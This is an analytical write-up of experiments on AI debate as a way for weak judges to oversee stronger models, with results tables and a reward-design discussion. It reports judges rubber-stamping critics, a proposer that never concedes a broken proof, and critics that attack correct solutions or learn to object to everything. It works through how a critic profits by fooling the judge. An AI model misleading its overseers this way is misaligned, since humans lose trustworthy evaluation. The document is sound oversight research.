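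A stronger critic may still be useful. Picking the strongest critiques leaves fewer of them, which makes the estimates noisier, and the team says the results are inconclusive. On the ten programming tasks, the stronger critic helped with five and clearly hurt with one. It helped when it could find an input that made the program fail.

In one of these tasks, a token moves at random on a tree with N branches of length M, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves until the token has visited every point. The proposer guessed the formula

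N·M·(N·M + N − 1)

from the single sample in the problem. With two branches of length one, this gives 6. A weak critique also worked out 6 as the true value and admitted that the formula matched, and the judge gave the proposer a score of 0.59. A strong critique put the true value at 4 and declared the formula broken, and the proposer's score fell to 0.

Arcadia Alignment presents the strong critique as a successful counterexample, but the critic's number is wrong. The correct value is 5, because the token needs one move to reach the first end, one to return, and on average three more to reach the other end. The formula fails on this input, so the critic's conclusion was still right. The judge, which could answer with only one word, apparently accepted the number without checking it. A critic could make a similar mistake just as confidently when arguing against a correct formula.

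Even with an ordinary critic, each solution's score is an average over many critiques. In a follow-up, a member of the team measured the benefit of averaging more critiques separately from the benefit of picking the strongest. Averaging helped a lot, but picking the strongest helped very little, except on programming tasks with a rebuttal. A training run that uses only one critique per solution, as DeepMind's did when training the proposer, would miss most of the benefit of averaging.

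DeepMind's frozen critic, by contrast, was no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that best-of-N only picks from solutions the model would write anyway, whereas a proposer in training can learn a trick that works on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that carry over between problems. It regards success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

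### Rebuttals and extra thinking

Adding a rebuttal from the proposer improved accuracy on the programming tasks and the puzzles. On Lean it lowered accuracy. The judge accepted more proofs, and fewer of the chosen proofs were correct.

The nature of the disputes may explain this. A debate about a program can depend on what it outputs for a small input, which a judge can work out. A debate about a Lean proof often depends on whether the library contains a theorem with a certain name, and a judge without access to the library has to rely on what the debaters say. The prompts also told the proposer never to concede, so a proposer with a broken proof had to keep insisting that it worked.

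The team tested whether the gains came only from generating more text. They let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest full debate contained, then submit a solution with no critic. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean. This control matched the length of a single debate, whereas each debate score drew on many critiques, so debate used more computation even on Lean, where it did worse.

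A second sample of 30 problems, chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time, gave similar results. Letting the judge reason before answering also changed little on the programming tasks, except that it made the version without a critic more accurate. The debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic sometimes announced several flaws, took them back one by one, and only then found a real error. By then the judge had reason to distrust it.

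### Critics that know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues used untrained critics that could agree with the proposer, and measured how well a weaker judge could label each solution as right or wrong. They tested this on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the set that Arcadia Alignment used.

They measured the judge by macro-F1. For right solutions, F1 is

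2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of right solutions accepted, FP the number of wrong ones accepted, and FN the number of right ones rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the same calculation for wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

The table shows how many points higher macro-F1 was with debate than with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer with no critic. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

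| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

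The last two differences were not significant. In the three pairings that improved, the judge mostly improved by accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones. Accepted wrong solutions fell from between 16% and 28% of all cases to between 8% and 19%, while rejected right ones changed little.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does without a critique, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them. In all five pairings the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that was not enough, since two pairings did not improve. In those two, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge, so the judge had little to gain from the critiques.

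Two of their transcripts show the difference checking makes. In one, a program has to build a tree with n points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The program accepted any total of at least n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic brought up the lower limit. The judge then tried a new case with three points and a total of 3, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

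In the other transcript, the critic correctly warned that a program fails when its input is 0. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table of checks, one of which relied on a special case for 0 that the program did not contain. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether each condition matters separately. Claude Opus labelled which judges had checked, and no human confirmed the labels.

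### How much a better judge would achieve

A stronger judge removed most of the advantage. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model. They also tried a simpler judge prompt that omitted the instructions to distrust the proposer and build an independent test. The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
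| --- | --- | --- |
| 35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| 35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| 122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| 122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

Debate scored about the same every time, and consultancy caught up. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge too suspicious when it had no critique to read. In one debate, that judge overruled a proposer and critic who were both right, citing a nonexistent bug that the code guarded against. No single prompt suited every model, since the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse.

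The remaining 7.3 points are a better estimate of what the critic added for the 35B judge. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. With two independent consultants instead of one, the judge's score rose by a non-significant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. The table also suggests that debate may be worthwhile when no stronger judge exists, since it lifted a weak judge to about the level of a stronger one.

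*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and reported gains from debate over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. One of the new gains is doubtful. With gpt-oss, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.682 in consultancy and 0.746 in debate, but 0.750 when it read only the solution. The consultant's defence had misled the judge, and debate only reversed that effect. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate scored higher than the solution alone, 0.690 to 0.641.

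### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

The same post gives reason to doubt how much checking the judges do. On the programming problems, the 35B Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues say the judge is probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view much of the time, although it was prompted to verify the solution itself. Critics also make more mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway, so copying doesn't explain the whole drop.

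If judges mostly copy the critic, debate works as long as the critic is good and honest. Untrained critics were fairly honest, rejecting correct solutions in only 0.8% to 1.7% of cases on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on programming. Their more common mistake was to approve a wrong solution. Elasky and colleagues think false objections are more common in programming because a made-up account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that cannot run the program. One critic left out a step that reduced a counter, concluded that a correct program failed, and repeated its faulty account after the proposer pointed out the omission.

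Wells and colleagues trained critics that learned to attack everything, and a judge that tends to copy the critic can't filter out the unfounded attacks. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge and critic also always came from closely related models, which may miss the same errors.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. With the smallest judge, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, without improving its macro-F1. Arnesen and colleagues had also found no benefit from replies on questions about stories. Arcadia Alignment found a benefit on programming, but it selected solutions by the judge's score, and a rebuttal can change which solution ranks first even when few verdicts change.

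These conclusions also depend on reliable answer keys. In earlier runs on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions in debate and 30% when it read only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to errors in the benchmark. One task, for example, asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and last day, but its test requires one date fewer. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Their explanation is reasonable, but they left the dataset out of the main results and have not reported new debates on the corrected version.

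### Is a critic that can agree still an adversary?

In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" but like a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with a helper. The commenter argued that research on supervising stronger models needs to test the case in which the other side is trying to win. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges accept more solutions in consultancy and F1 can penalise that even if the judges are no worse at telling right from wrong.

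Elasky and colleagues answered the statistical point well. On the programming problems, random judges with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That is a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 they observed. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of right solutions accepted plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus 1. J is zero for any random judge, whatever its acceptance rate. All five gains remained significant on this measure, and so did the gains in plain accuracy.

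They agreed that their debate is not adversarial, but they had wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy. Wells and colleagues used a critic that always objects because, when two models each proposed a solution, they often gave essentially the same one, then agreed or argued about trivial details. Elasky and colleagues dropped a similar two-proposal design early on because the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other.

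For training, Elasky and colleagues propose a reward that allows the two sides to agree. If the sides disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose when their answer is wrong, and otherwise neither receives anything. The researchers plan to compare this with a game in which the sides always oppose each other.

The proposed reward would restrain false objections only if the judge usually recognized them as false. On tasks without an answer key, the judge decides who was wrong. Suppose a critic gets a reward of 1 for winning a disagreement and -1 for losing it. It gets nothing for agreeing with a solution that the judge would accept, so it gains on average by attacking a correct solution whenever the attack is more than 50% likely to fool the judge. DeepMind's critic had a reason to object however unlikely it was to win, so the new reward would be an improvement with a reasonably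 good judge. With a judge as easy to sway as Llama 3.1 8B, the critic might still learn to attack everything.
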